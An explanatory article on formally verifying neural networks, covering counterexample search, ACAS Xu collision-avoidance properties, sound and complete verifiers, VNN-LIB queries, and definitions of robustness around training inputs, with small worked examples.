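# Checking that a property holds for every input by searching for a counterexample

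## What it means for a property to hold for every input

Neural network verification is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that hardware or software meets a precise specification. For a neural network, the specification is usually a universal property, meaning a claim that some condition holds for every input in a stated region. For example, an engineer might want a proof that a network for avoiding mid-air collisions never orders a turn while the other aircraft is far off, whatever its exact distance, direction and speed. A single input in the region that violates the condition, called a counterexample, makes the claim false, and much of the field consists of ways to search for one.

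Researchers have compared their verification programs in a yearly competition since 2020. In the latest round, 13 programs worked on networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### A network as a function

For verification, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are scores, one for each possible label. The network's answer is the label with the highest score.

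The computation runs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum z. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

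Without the ReLUs, a network of any depth would be a single linear function, and checking a property of a linear function over a box is easy. The ReLUs put kinks into the function in places that nobody chose, and a network with several hundred ReLUs can have a great many kinks.

Nobody chooses a neural network's weights individually, because they come from training. A training algorithm starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a finite set of examples. Developers hope the network will generalize, meaning that it will also behave well on inputs outside that set. It often does, but training doesn't prove that it will.

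### What a finite test leaves open

People usually check a network by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) points out that the input space is effectively infinite, so no collection of inputs covers it. A ReLU network can behave well on thousands of closely spaced inputs and still behave badly between them, and a small construction shows why.

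Take a network with a single input x between 0 and 1, and suppose that a developer tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three extra ReLU units can compute

s(x) = ReLU(x − 0.51) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.55) + ReLU(x − 0.59).

The function s(x) is 0 up to x = 0.51, rises to 0.04 at x = 0.55, falls back to 0 at x = 0.59 and stays there. Subtracting 100·s(x) from the network's output lowers it by 4 at x = 0.55 but leaves it unchanged at all eleven test points. The original and modified networks therefore have identical test results, although one of them may be badly wrong near 0.55. Testing at a thousand points narrows the gaps between points, but a narrower dip with larger weights can fit into any gap that remains.

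Training isn't designed to produce dips like this one, and tests are still useful. If the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs, a long run of passed tests is good evidence that failures are rare. But it is no evidence about an input that somebody picks because the network fails on it. Such inputs occur in practice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that slight changes to a correctly classified input can lead a network to misclassify it.

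### The aircraft networks of ACAS Xu

*Reluplex*, which introduced a verification algorithm of the same name, took its main test case from aviation, and competitions between verifiers still use that case today. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that warn an aircraft of a possible collision and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can hold its course, or a left or right turn at either a weak rate (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong rate (3 degrees per second).

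The original system looked its advisories up in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how an optimization procedure filled the table with a score for each advisory in each of millions of situations. Seven numbers define a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the direction in which the intruder lies
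- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A version reduced to 120 million grid points still needed more than 2 gigabytes, which was too much for certified avionics, where less than 120 megabytes would be acceptable. So Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the table.

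The prototype that Katz and colleagues examined consists of 45 such networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Fixing those two values leaves five inputs per network. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and outputs five scores, one for each advisory. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Julian and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which the highest score is chosen, so a property has to be written for the convention its network uses. The 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

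The network uses less memory than the table, but it is harder to certify. The table holds finitely many scores, and for a situation between two grid points the system uses the nearest one, so in principle someone could check every entry. The network is a continuous function, with its own scores at every point between the grid points. It also doesn't reproduce the table exactly at the grid points. Julian and colleagues designed a training penalty to preserve the table's preferred advisory, and for the four turning advisories their network then agreed with the table in 90 to 94 percent of the states. In simulated encounters the network still did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. This is evidence in the network's favor, but it doesn't show that the network never issues a bad advisory.

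Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judge this insufficient for the networks, since they could still behave wrongly between the simulated cases. They say their own map of the advisories in a head-on encounter has the same limitation, because it comes from a finite set of samples and the advisory may be wrong for other inputs.

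### Input region and output condition

To prove anything about "every distant intruder", someone must first define that phrase in numbers. Liu and colleagues write a property as an implication: if the input x is in a set X, then the output f(x) is in a set Y. The set X is the input region, and membership in Y is the output condition.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind for ACAS Xu. They paraphrase the tenth as requiring the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. This property has the following input region:

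| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 36,000 to 60,760 feet |
| Direction of the intruder, counterclockwise from the aircraft's own heading | 0.7 to 3.141592 radians |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own | −3.141592 to −3.131592 radians |
| Own speed | 900 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 600 to 1,200 feet per second |

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores.

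The formal property is much narrower than the paraphrase. It covers only an intruder on the left, from about 40 degrees off the nose to directly behind, that is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. It applies to one of the 45 networks, the one for a previous advisory of "strong left" and 20 seconds until loss of vertical separation. A proof would not cover an intruder on the right, or one at 30,000 feet. The sixth property on the list has nearly the same paraphrase, but it applies to a different network, starts at 12,000 feet and includes both sides, so its region consists of two separate boxes. It helps to check the table of input ranges behind any claim that a network "always" does something.

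Output conditions also vary. The first of the ten properties only requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500, which doesn't determine which advisory is chosen. The third requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. The eighth allows either of two advisories.

Some useful claims compare two inputs, such as the claim that a larger input must never lead to a smaller output. These claims can be put into the same form by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's older file format could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, but a new version released in 2026 can.

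The ten original properties are still part of the competition. Four of them apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which gives 186 separate problems.

### The margin and the box

A condition on five scores is easier to reason about when it is reduced to one number. The margin m(x) is a number computed from the network's output that is positive exactly when the condition holds at x. For the tenth ACAS Xu property, the margin can be the lowest of the four turning scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". If the lowest turning score is 12, a "clear of conflict" score of 10 gives a margin of 2, so the condition holds, while a score of 15 gives a margin of −3, so it fails. For a classifier that picks the label with the highest score, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the right label's score minus the highest score of any other label. In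 both cases, the property holds exactly when m is above 0 throughout the region.

Most papers use regions with a simple shape. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an input is the set of all inputs that differ from it by at most ε in every coordinate, so it is a box. The region in the table above is also a box, though its sides have different lengths.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network has a given property. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only when it does. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returns "unknown" never certifies a false property. A complete verifier is a sound verifier that, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

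Authors define completeness somewhat differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it predicts every true property to be true. By that definition, a program that always answers "holds" is complete, so completeness is useful only together with soundness. Liu and colleagues require a complete solver never to return "unknown" and to report only real violations. They list termination, the guarantee that the program finishes after finitely many steps, as a separate requirement.

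A verifier can be sound without being complete if it overestimates the set of possible outputs. It computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the region. If the whole range satisfies the condition, so does the network. If part of the range violates it, the network may violate it too, or the estimate may be too loose, and the verifier cannot determine which. *FAME* (2026) describes the outcome as a "don't know" state, in which the claim is true but the verifier cannot prove it.

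The opposite error is to work with a range that is too small. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the region and then searches outward from the most extreme outputs it has found. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". For example, a search like this could miss the narrow dip near x = 0.55 and compute a range that leaves out the dip's outputs.

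A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it is given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the developers' description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it will always reach a true or false result if it can run long enough. In the 2026 competition, a verifier had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, and even a complete verifier that ran out of time had not shown whether the property held.

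### A network small enough to work by hand

Real networks are too large to follow on paper. The ideas all appear, however, in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLU units, whose single output is already the margin:

m(x) = 1.8 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The first unit adds the two inputs, and the second subtracts x2 from x1. The output is 1.8 minus the two units' activations. The region is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around (0, 0), which is the box of all points with both x1 and x2 between −ε and ε. The property is that m is above 0 everywhere in this box.

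At the centre, both units receive 0, so m(0, 0) = 1.8 and the condition holds. The point (0.5, 0) is in the box when ε is at least 0.5. At that point, each unit receives 0.5 and outputs 0.5, so the margin is 1.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is still positive.

The network passes both tests, although moving one coordinate by 0.5 reduced its margin by 1.0. The box contains infinitely many untested points, including points where x2 is not 0. If we knew only these two values of m, it could dip at any of the untested points, but we also know its formula. What do 1.8 and 0.8 establish about the whole box, and what would it take to establish the rest?

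## Why "it always holds" and "no counterexample exists" are the same claim

The margins 1.8 and 0.8 are upper bounds on the lowest margin in the box. When ε is 0.5, the box contains a point with a margin of 0.8, so the lowest margin is at most 0.8. Its exact value depends on all the untested points, and the usual way to deal with them is to negate the claim and search for a point where the claim fails.

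### From "every" to "none"

Let X be the input region and P(x) the output condition at x. The implication "if x is in X, then P(x) holds" can fail at x in only one way, which is that x is in X and P(x) is false. So the property is false exactly when some x in X violates P, and true exactly when no such x exists. In symbols,

∀x ∈ X: P(x)  ⇔  ¬∃x ∈ X: ¬P(x),

where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not". Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, simply defines "for every" as an abbreviation for "there is no exception". The equivalence assumes only that P(x) is definitely true or definitely false at each x.

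The search for a counterexample negates the condition but keeps the same range of inputs. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) gives the example of a function that should stay at or below a threshold for every x between l and u, inclusive. A counterexample is an x in that range where the function's value is above the threshold. An x outside the range is not a counterexample, even if the function exceeds the threshold there.

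For the two-input network, the verification query is whether there are numbers x1 and x2, both between −ε and ε, with

1.8 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.

SAT means that such a pair exists and the property fails. UNSAT means that none exists and the property holds.

### The lowest margin

The property holds if and only if the minimum of the margin m over X is positive, so checking it can be treated as a minimisation problem. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) puts all its verification problems in this form and decides each one by the sign of the minimum. The exact minimum isn't needed, because a single input with a margin of 0 or less refutes the property, and any proven lower bound above 0 establishes it.

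The two-input network is simple enough that we can calculate its lowest margin exactly. The sum ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, these are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None exceeds 2ε in the box, and 2·x1 equals 2ε when x1 = ε, so the lowest margin is 1.8 − 2ε. For ε = 0.5 it is 0.8, so the point (0.5, 0) was one of the worst in the box, which the tests alone could not show.

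This form of the claim relies on m having a lowest value, but a function can approach a value without ever reaching it. The extreme value theorem guarantees a lowest value for a continuous function on a bounded region that is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. A ReLU network is continuous because it consists of additions, multiplications by constants and ReLUs, none of which makes the output jump. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) point out in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* that typical specifications, including those for ACAS Xu, use closed and bounded boxes.

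For the two-input network with ε = 0.9, the property holds if the box excludes its edges, because every remaining point has a positive margin. But the margins get arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no lowest margin and no positive lower bound for all of them. If the box includes its edges, the point (0.9, 0) has a margin of exactly 0 and violates the property. When a property holds on a closed and bounded region, the lowest margin exists and is positive, so it is a positive lower bound for every margin in the region.

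If the minimum is exactly 0, whether the property holds depends on how it treats equality. Boetius and colleagues count a value of 0 as satisfying the condition, so their property holds if and only if the minimum is non-negative. At ε = 0.9, the two-input network satisfies "m ≥ 0" but not "m > 0". A specification and its query must treat 0 the same way. Bunel and colleagues state their example property with "at least", but their constraint for a counterexample also admits an output of exactly 0, so an input with that output would both satisfy the property and count as a violation. In a classifier, a margin of 0 is a tie between two labels, and the answer depends on a tie-breaking rule (Bollig's takes the label with the lowest number), so it is more cautious to count ties as violations.

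### What a single input can settle

At ε = 1, the box contains the point (1, 0). Both units receive 1 and output 1, so the margin is 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2 and the property is false. Anyone can check this by running the network on the point, so it doesn't matter whether the point came from a solver, a lucky guess or a faulty program. Rounding errors, discussed later, complicate this check a little.

The yearly verification competition uses this check to settle disputes. Its organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. According to Kaulen and colleagues, when programs disagree, one that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it. In 2025 the organisers ran the networks on the supplied inputs and ignored the outputs that the programs had reported.

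An UNSAT answer is much harder to check than a SAT answer. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the competition's file format so that a solver returns either a satisfying input or only the verdict that the query is unsatisfiable. A standard format for proofs of that verdict is still only a proposal.

Failing to find a counterexample is weaker still. At ε = 1, the violating points of the two-input network form a strip along one side of the box, where x1 is at least 0.9, and two small triangles next to it. Together they make up 5.25 percent of the box. Someone who tests ten random points has about a 58 percent chance of missing all of them, in which case the false property passes every test. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one. A search does that only if it covers the whole region, either by trying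 every input, if there are finitely many, or by dividing the region into pieces and bounding the margin on each.

### Negating a specification

For a classifier, the property is often that the correct label scores higher than every other label. Its negation is that some other label scores at least as high. With K labels, this negation is a disjunction ("or") of K − 1 cases, each of which gives a query with a single inequality. A network that recognises the ten digits therefore needs nine queries per region, and one with 1,000 labels needs 999. The property holds only if every query is UNSAT, since a single SAT answer refutes it.

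The ACAS Xu properties show how the shape of the condition changes under negation:

| Property | Violation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores | One of the four turning scores is as low or lower | 4, with one inequality each |
| "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | It is at or below all four turning scores | 1, with four inequalities |
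| One of two permitted advisories has the lowest score | One of the other three scores is lower than both | 3, with two inequalities each |

Negating a property to describe its violation turns "and" into "or" and "or" into "and". The documentation of Vehicle, a tool that translates specifications into queries, warns that many verifiers don't support "or", so one readable property may become many queries. Vehicle generates these queries and combines the answers.

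A few extra units can also combine the cases into one number. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) adds one ReLU per comparison and sums the results. If the right label scores 5 and its rivals score 3 and 6, the new units compute ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 and ReLU(6 − 5) = 1. The sum is 1, and a positive sum means that some rival is ahead. A tie and a clear win for the right label both add 0, so this encoding can't count ties as violations. Taking the largest difference without applying ReLU, here 1, separates the two, since a tie gives 0 and a clear win gives a negative number. Bunel and colleagues build their encodings from units that output their largest input.

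Most verifiers read queries in the VNN-LIB format, and a VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample. In the notation of its first version, the query for the two-input network at ε = 1 looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (>= X1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y0 0.0))
```

X0 and X1 are the two inputs, Y0 is the output, and the comparison sign comes before the two things it compares. The first four lines describe the box, and the last describes the violation. The query is whether some pair of inputs satisfies all five lines, so UNSAT means that the property holds for every pair in the box.

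An engineer can easily get this backwards by writing the desired condition, a positive margin, in the last line instead of its negation. A network with a negative margin on the whole box would then produce UNSAT, and the engineer would conclude that the property was proven when it fails for every input in the box.

### Empty and mistaken regions

If someone mistypes a bound and requires x1 to be at least 1 and at most −1, no input satisfies the file, whatever the network does. The answer is UNSAT and the property holds, because a claim about every member of an empty set has no exceptions. Logicians call such a claim vacuously true. "It always holds" and "no counterexample exists" are still equivalent here, but the result gives no information about the network. A simple check is to delete the line that encodes the violation and run the query again. The answer should now be SAT, and if it is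 UNSAT, the region is empty.

A nonempty region can still contain the wrong inputs. The tenth ACAS Xu property restricts the intruder's direction to between 0.7 and 3.141592 radians. If a network took directions in degrees, the same bounds would describe a range less than 2.5 degrees wide, and a verifier could correctly prove the property there. No solver can detect this error, because the query is well formed and the answer is right, so a person has to check that the numbers mean what they are supposed to mean.

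### Properties of pairs

If a property compares two inputs, a counterexample must be a pair of inputs, because no single input can violate it. Monotonicity, for example, requires that a larger input never lead to a smaller output (or never to a larger one). Fairness can also compare two inputs. A bank may require that its network give two loan applicants the same answer if they differ only in gender. The counterexample is then a pair of runs, one from each of two copies of the network placed side by side. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) calls this arrangement self-composition.

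For example, take the claim that the margin of the two-input network never rises when x2 rises. The query uses two copies of the network, one with inputs x1 and x2 and the other with inputs x1′ and x2′. It requires x1′ = x1, x2′ ≥ x2 and a higher margin in the second copy. The points (0, −0.5) and (0, 0) satisfy it, with margins of 1.3 and 1.8, so the claim is false. The counterexample is the pair of points, since neither violates the claim by itself. The corresponding claim about x1 is true because raising x1 can only raise what both units receive, so its query is UNSAT.

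The reduction still applies in full, but the query is twice as large. For an ACAS Xu network it has 600 ReLUs instead of 300, and the time to solve a query can grow much faster than its size. Before VNN-LIB could express such queries, people merged the two copies into a single network file. Roy and colleagues object that a solver could then no longer share bounds between the copies, and that it checked a different file from the one in use. In the new version of VNN-LIB, a declaration marks one network as equal to another, so a solver can reuse results about one copy for the other.

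### "For every x there is a y"

Bollig's notes include the property that a network can produce every possible output, meaning that for every y there is an x with f(x) = y. The negation is that there is a y that no x produces. Such a y would be a counterexample, but running the network can't confirm that no x produces it.

Suppose someone claims that the two-input network's margin takes every value from 0 to 1.8 on the box with ε = 0.5. The value 0.5 is a counterexample, but confirming this requires knowing that the lowest margin in the box is 0.8, which is itself a claim about every input. The original claim is still logically equivalent to saying that no counterexample exists, but refuting it is no longer easy, because checking even one candidate takes a complete proof.

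Bollig shows that an algorithm can in principle decide such properties for ReLU networks. VNN-LIB can't express these properties, because its only "there is" applies to all the inputs together and its assertions can't contain another "for every". Cohen and Stricman faced the same pattern when they searched for new weights that would make a network safe on every input. They classify that problem as Σ2-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than an ordinary query. Their method handled networks with up to a few hundred parameters.

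The difficulty disappears if the inner choice is among a few options. For example, the property "in every situation, at least one of the five advisories scores below 1,500" is violated when all five scores are 1,500 or more. Searching for such a situation is an ordinary query with five inequalities.

### Claims about probabilities

A single counterexample doesn't refute the claim that at least 90 percent of a region is safe. The two-input network at ε = 1 satisfies that claim even though (1, 0) is a violation, because only 5.25 percent of its box violates the condition. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) make the related criticism that ordinary verification may return SAT both for a network that fails in a tiny part of the region and for one that fails all over it.

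Here the task is to measure how much of the region violates the condition, so finding one such input is not enough. An exact method that Marzari and colleagues describe keeps cutting the region in half until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, running a verifier at every step, which can take an enormous amount of computation. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that even for networks whose units take only two values, the counting problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

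Sampling takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. If n random inputs all pass, a statistical result that Marzari and colleagues use gives confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the region is safe. So 459 passed tests give 99 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the region is safe, however many inputs the network has. But the sample has to be large enough. In a small illustration, Marzari and colleagues draw two points, find positive values at both and conclude that the region is completely safe. By their formula, two points give 19 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the region is safe. However large n is, the formula gives 0 confidence that the whole region is safe (R = 1).

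### Conditions that nobody can write down

A solver can search for a violation only if the violation is written as a formula. "The network's answers are always harmless" is still the same claim as "no harmful answer exists", but no one has a formula for a harmful answer, so a solver can't search for one. Bollig makes this point about an animal classifier, which is correct if it recognises a dog as a dog. Writing down mathematically which pictures show a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

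A person can judge that a particular answer is harmful without a definition of harm that covers every case, so a counterexample still counts. But without such a definition, we can't prove that no counterexample exists. A second network that scores answers for harm could replace the definition, since the new VNN-LIB allows queries over several networks. UNSAT would then prove only that the second network never gives a bad score, and some of its scores may be wrong.

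For image classifiers, researchers usually replace the condition with one they can write. They can't define "dog", but they can take a picture that a person has labelled as a dog and require the network to give the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly.

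## Boxes around training inputs

A solver needs a number for "slightly". The usual measure is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference between two inputs in any single coordinate. In these terms, the L-infinity ball of radius ε around a labelled example c consists of all inputs x with

max |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε,

where i runs over all the coordinates. The largest of several numbers is at most ε exactly when each of them is. So this condition is the same as one interval per coordinate, cᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + ε, and the ball is a box with sides of length 2ε. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, write it out this way for images of 784 pixels, with a lower and an upper bound on the change in each pixel.

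### Why a box and not a sphere

The L2 ball uses straight-line distance, so it limits the sum of the squared changes. If one coordinate moves far from the centre, the others must stay close to it. In a box, each coordinate can move independently of the others.

This makes boxes easy to compute with. A weighted sum is lowest over a box when each coordinate is at whichever end of its interval lowers the sum. That lowest value is the sum at the centre minus ε times the total of the weights' absolute values. In the two-input network, for example, the first unit receives x1 + x2, so with ε = 0.5 its input lies between −1 and 1. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) encode the box for a solver directly as linear constraints and bounds on variables, which isn't possible with an L2 ball.

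In high dimensions the two shapes are very different. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. The centre of each face of the box is then 0.031 from the original image in ordinary distance. The corners are √3072 times as far away, or about 1.74, and a random point in the box is typically about 1.00 away.

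An L2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain this box. But a ball that large also contains the image with a single pixel changed from black to white, because that change has a length of √3, or about 1.73. The box excludes that image because it allows every pixel to change slightly but none to change a lot. A radius chosen for one shape is therefore a poor guide to the radius for the other.

In the two-input network, the box and the L2 ball of radius ε around (0, 0) happen to have the same lowest margin, because the box's worst point, (ε, 0), is also in the ball.

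### One label for a whole box

Katz and colleagues describe obtaining a specification as a key challenge in verifying software, and neural networks in particular. Robustness to small changes is attractive because it is desirable for every network, so nobody has to write a new property for each system. For a classifier, the argument runs as follows:

1. The example c has the correct label.
2. No change of at most ε per coordinate alters the true label.
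3. So the label of c is correct for every input in the ball, and the network should give it.

A single label thus gives a requirement for infinitely many inputs, but the conclusion is only as good as the two premises.

The first premise is false when the dataset contains a wrong label. If someone has labelled a wolf as a dog, a network that correctly answers "wolf" fails the check, and a network that has learned the error can pass it on the whole ball. Katz and colleagues avoid using the dataset's label by requiring the network to give the same answer throughout the ball as at the centre. But a network that calls a dog a cat can pass this check by answering "cat" throughout the ball. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, still prefer to compare with the network's own output where possible, since this keeps robustness separate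 from accuracy.

The second premise can fail even if every label is right. Suppose two pictures, one labelled 7 and the other 9, differ by at most 12 brightness steps in every pixel. The picture halfway between them differs by at most 6 steps from each, so with a radius of 8 steps it is in both balls. The network would have to label it both 7 and 9, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises whenever two examples with different labels are at most 2ε apart. We can look for such pairs by measuring distances between examples in the dataset, without running a network or a verifier.

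A larger ε makes this worse. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, because any brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5. No classifier can then meet the specification for a dataset with two labels, because it would have to give the grey picture both. Even at ε = 0.1, the background can brighten by 0.1 while a pen stroke darkens by 0.1, so a stroke at most 0.2 brighter than its background can disappear. If that stroke is what makes the digit a 9, the ball contains pictures that are not 9s.

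The same ε also need not suit every example. Katz and colleagues point out that an input deep inside a class should have a large robust neighbourhood, while near a boundary between two classes even a tiny one may be acceptable. Given a complete verifier, a binary search finds the largest radius at which the network's answer stays the same. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes this radius directly by searching for the violating input nearest to the centre. For the two-input network and the centre (0, 0), that input is (0.9, 0), so the property holds for every ε below 0.9. This radius shows where the network's answer changes, but no solver can determine whether the correct answer changes there too.

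People sometimes choose ε or filter the inputs to make a benchmark suitably difficult. Kaulen and colleagues include a set of image-classifier problems with ε = 1/255, whose developers removed images if an attack had succeeded on them or a simple verifier could handle them. The developers of a power-grid benchmark adjusted the size of the changes according to whether projected gradient descent (PGD) easily found a violation. Results on such problems are useful for comparing verifiers, but they don't show how often a network is robust to changes that matter in use.

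### Harmless changes outside the box

Moving a picture one pixel to the left usually doesn't change its true label. But if the picture has a sharp edge between black and white, some pixels along the edge change by a full 1.0, which is about 32 times the ball's radius of 8/255. The shifted picture is then far outside the ball, so a proof about the ball doesn't cover it. The same is true of many small rotations. A network can therefore be proven robust around a photograph and still fail when the camera moves slightly.

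Some benchmarks start from the physical change instead. In MetaRoom, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, a camera in a room moves or turns slightly, such as by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. MetaRoom's developers project the resulting images from a dense three-dimensional map, find the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes, and use these as the bounds of a box. The box contains every image from the movement, along with many combinations of pixel values that no camera position produces.

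Another benchmark puts a second network in front of the classifier. The second network takes an image and a few numbers that describe a distortion, in this case a shear, and produces the distorted image. The verifier searches a small region of those numbers for a counterexample. A proof covers every image the second network produces from that region, so it applies to real shears only to the extent that the network reproduces them accurately.

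### Four definitions of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings in this literature. Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions, each of which requires something of every x in the ball around c:

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The dataset's label for c has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The score of that label is above a threshold η |
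| Standard robustness | The output differs from the output at c by at most δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output differs from the output at c by at most L times the distance between x and c |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε, because no x in the ball is further than ε from c. In the two-input network, moving a distance d away from (0, 0) changes the margin by at most 2d, so L is 2, and at ε = 0.5 the margin can change by at most 1. Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness for a given L. An output that jumps by 0.1 when the input moves by 0.001 can satisfy standard robustness with δ = 0.1, but Lipschitz robustness would need an L of at least 100.

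If the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because the other labels together have less than half of the probability. With a lower threshold, the implication no longer holds. At η = 0.4, for example, the right label could have probability 0.41 and another label 0.45.

Neither of the two definitions based on labels implies either of the two based on changes in the output, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51 percent probability. If a small change to the image raises this to 91 percent, the label stays the same although the output has changed a lot. If it lowers the probability to 49 percent, the label flips to 9 although the output has hardly changed. They argue that the jump to 91 percent is the real fault, and they recommend avoiding both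 label-based definitions because they can produce contradictory requirements near class boundaries.

If no score can change by more than δ within the box, the label also stays the same, provided it leads by more than 2δ at the centre. With δ = 0.05, a digit that the network classifies as a 7 with 85 percent probability keeps its label, but one at 51 percent may not.

These differences affect experimental results. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks with 30 ReLUs on pictures of clothing and ran Marabou, a complete verifier, on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. For an ordinarily trained network, Marabou verified classification robustness at 1.5 percent of the images and standard robustness, with δ = 10, at 0.5 percent. For a network trained for Lipschitz robustness, the figures were 34 and 100 percent. But Marabou did not verify Lipschitz robustness, with L = 10, at any image for any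 network. At ε = 0.1 that property limits the change in the output to 1, a tenth of what the standard test allowed. They also consider Lipschitz robustness not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, so the zeros may partly reflect the solver.

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a drone controller around each training point and lets the output change by up to L divided by ε. Lipschitz robustness would allow a change of at most L times ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the paper's limit is 10 rather than 0.1.

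Katz and colleagues tested a definition close to standard robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks. They chose five arbitrary inputs and required every advisory's score to change by less than a set limit within a radius of 0.018 around each input. Two inputs failed with a limit of 0.01, one failed with 0.02, and all five passed with 0.03. The last of those five proofs took more than ten hours on a single machine. The claim that a network "is robust" at an input has a definite meaning only if the radius and the limit are given.

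### The space between the balls

All four definitions are local, meaning that each concerns a ball around one chosen input. Verifying the ball around every training example therefore doesn't prove that the network is safe in general. The network from the first section with the narrow dip between 0.51 and 0.59 is an example. A ball of radius 0.01 around the test point 0.5 ends at 0.51, and one around 0.6 begins at 0.59. The networks with and without the dip are therefore identical on the balls around all eleven test points, and any proof about these balls holds for both.

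In one dimension, these balls cover a fifth of the interval, but for images the fraction is negligible. The clothing dataset that Casadio and colleagues used has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, and with ε = 0.1 all their balls together contain less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the volume of possible images. This isn't alarming by itself, because most of the remaining volume is noise that nobody will ever photograph. The balls' coverage of new pictures matters more than their volume. A new picture of a shirt is outside a training picture's ball if even one pixel differs by more than 0.1. Casadio and colleagues explain that the union of the training balls serves as an approximation to the unknown set of realistic inputs. A developer can test the approximation by counting how many held-out pictures are in at least one ball.

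Suppose a developer draws 459 new inputs at random from the same source as future inputs, and a sound verifier proves that the network is robust around each one. By the formula in the previous section, the developer can then be 99 percent confident that the network is robust around at least 99 percent of future inputs. Training examples can't replace the new inputs, because training has adapted the network to those examples.

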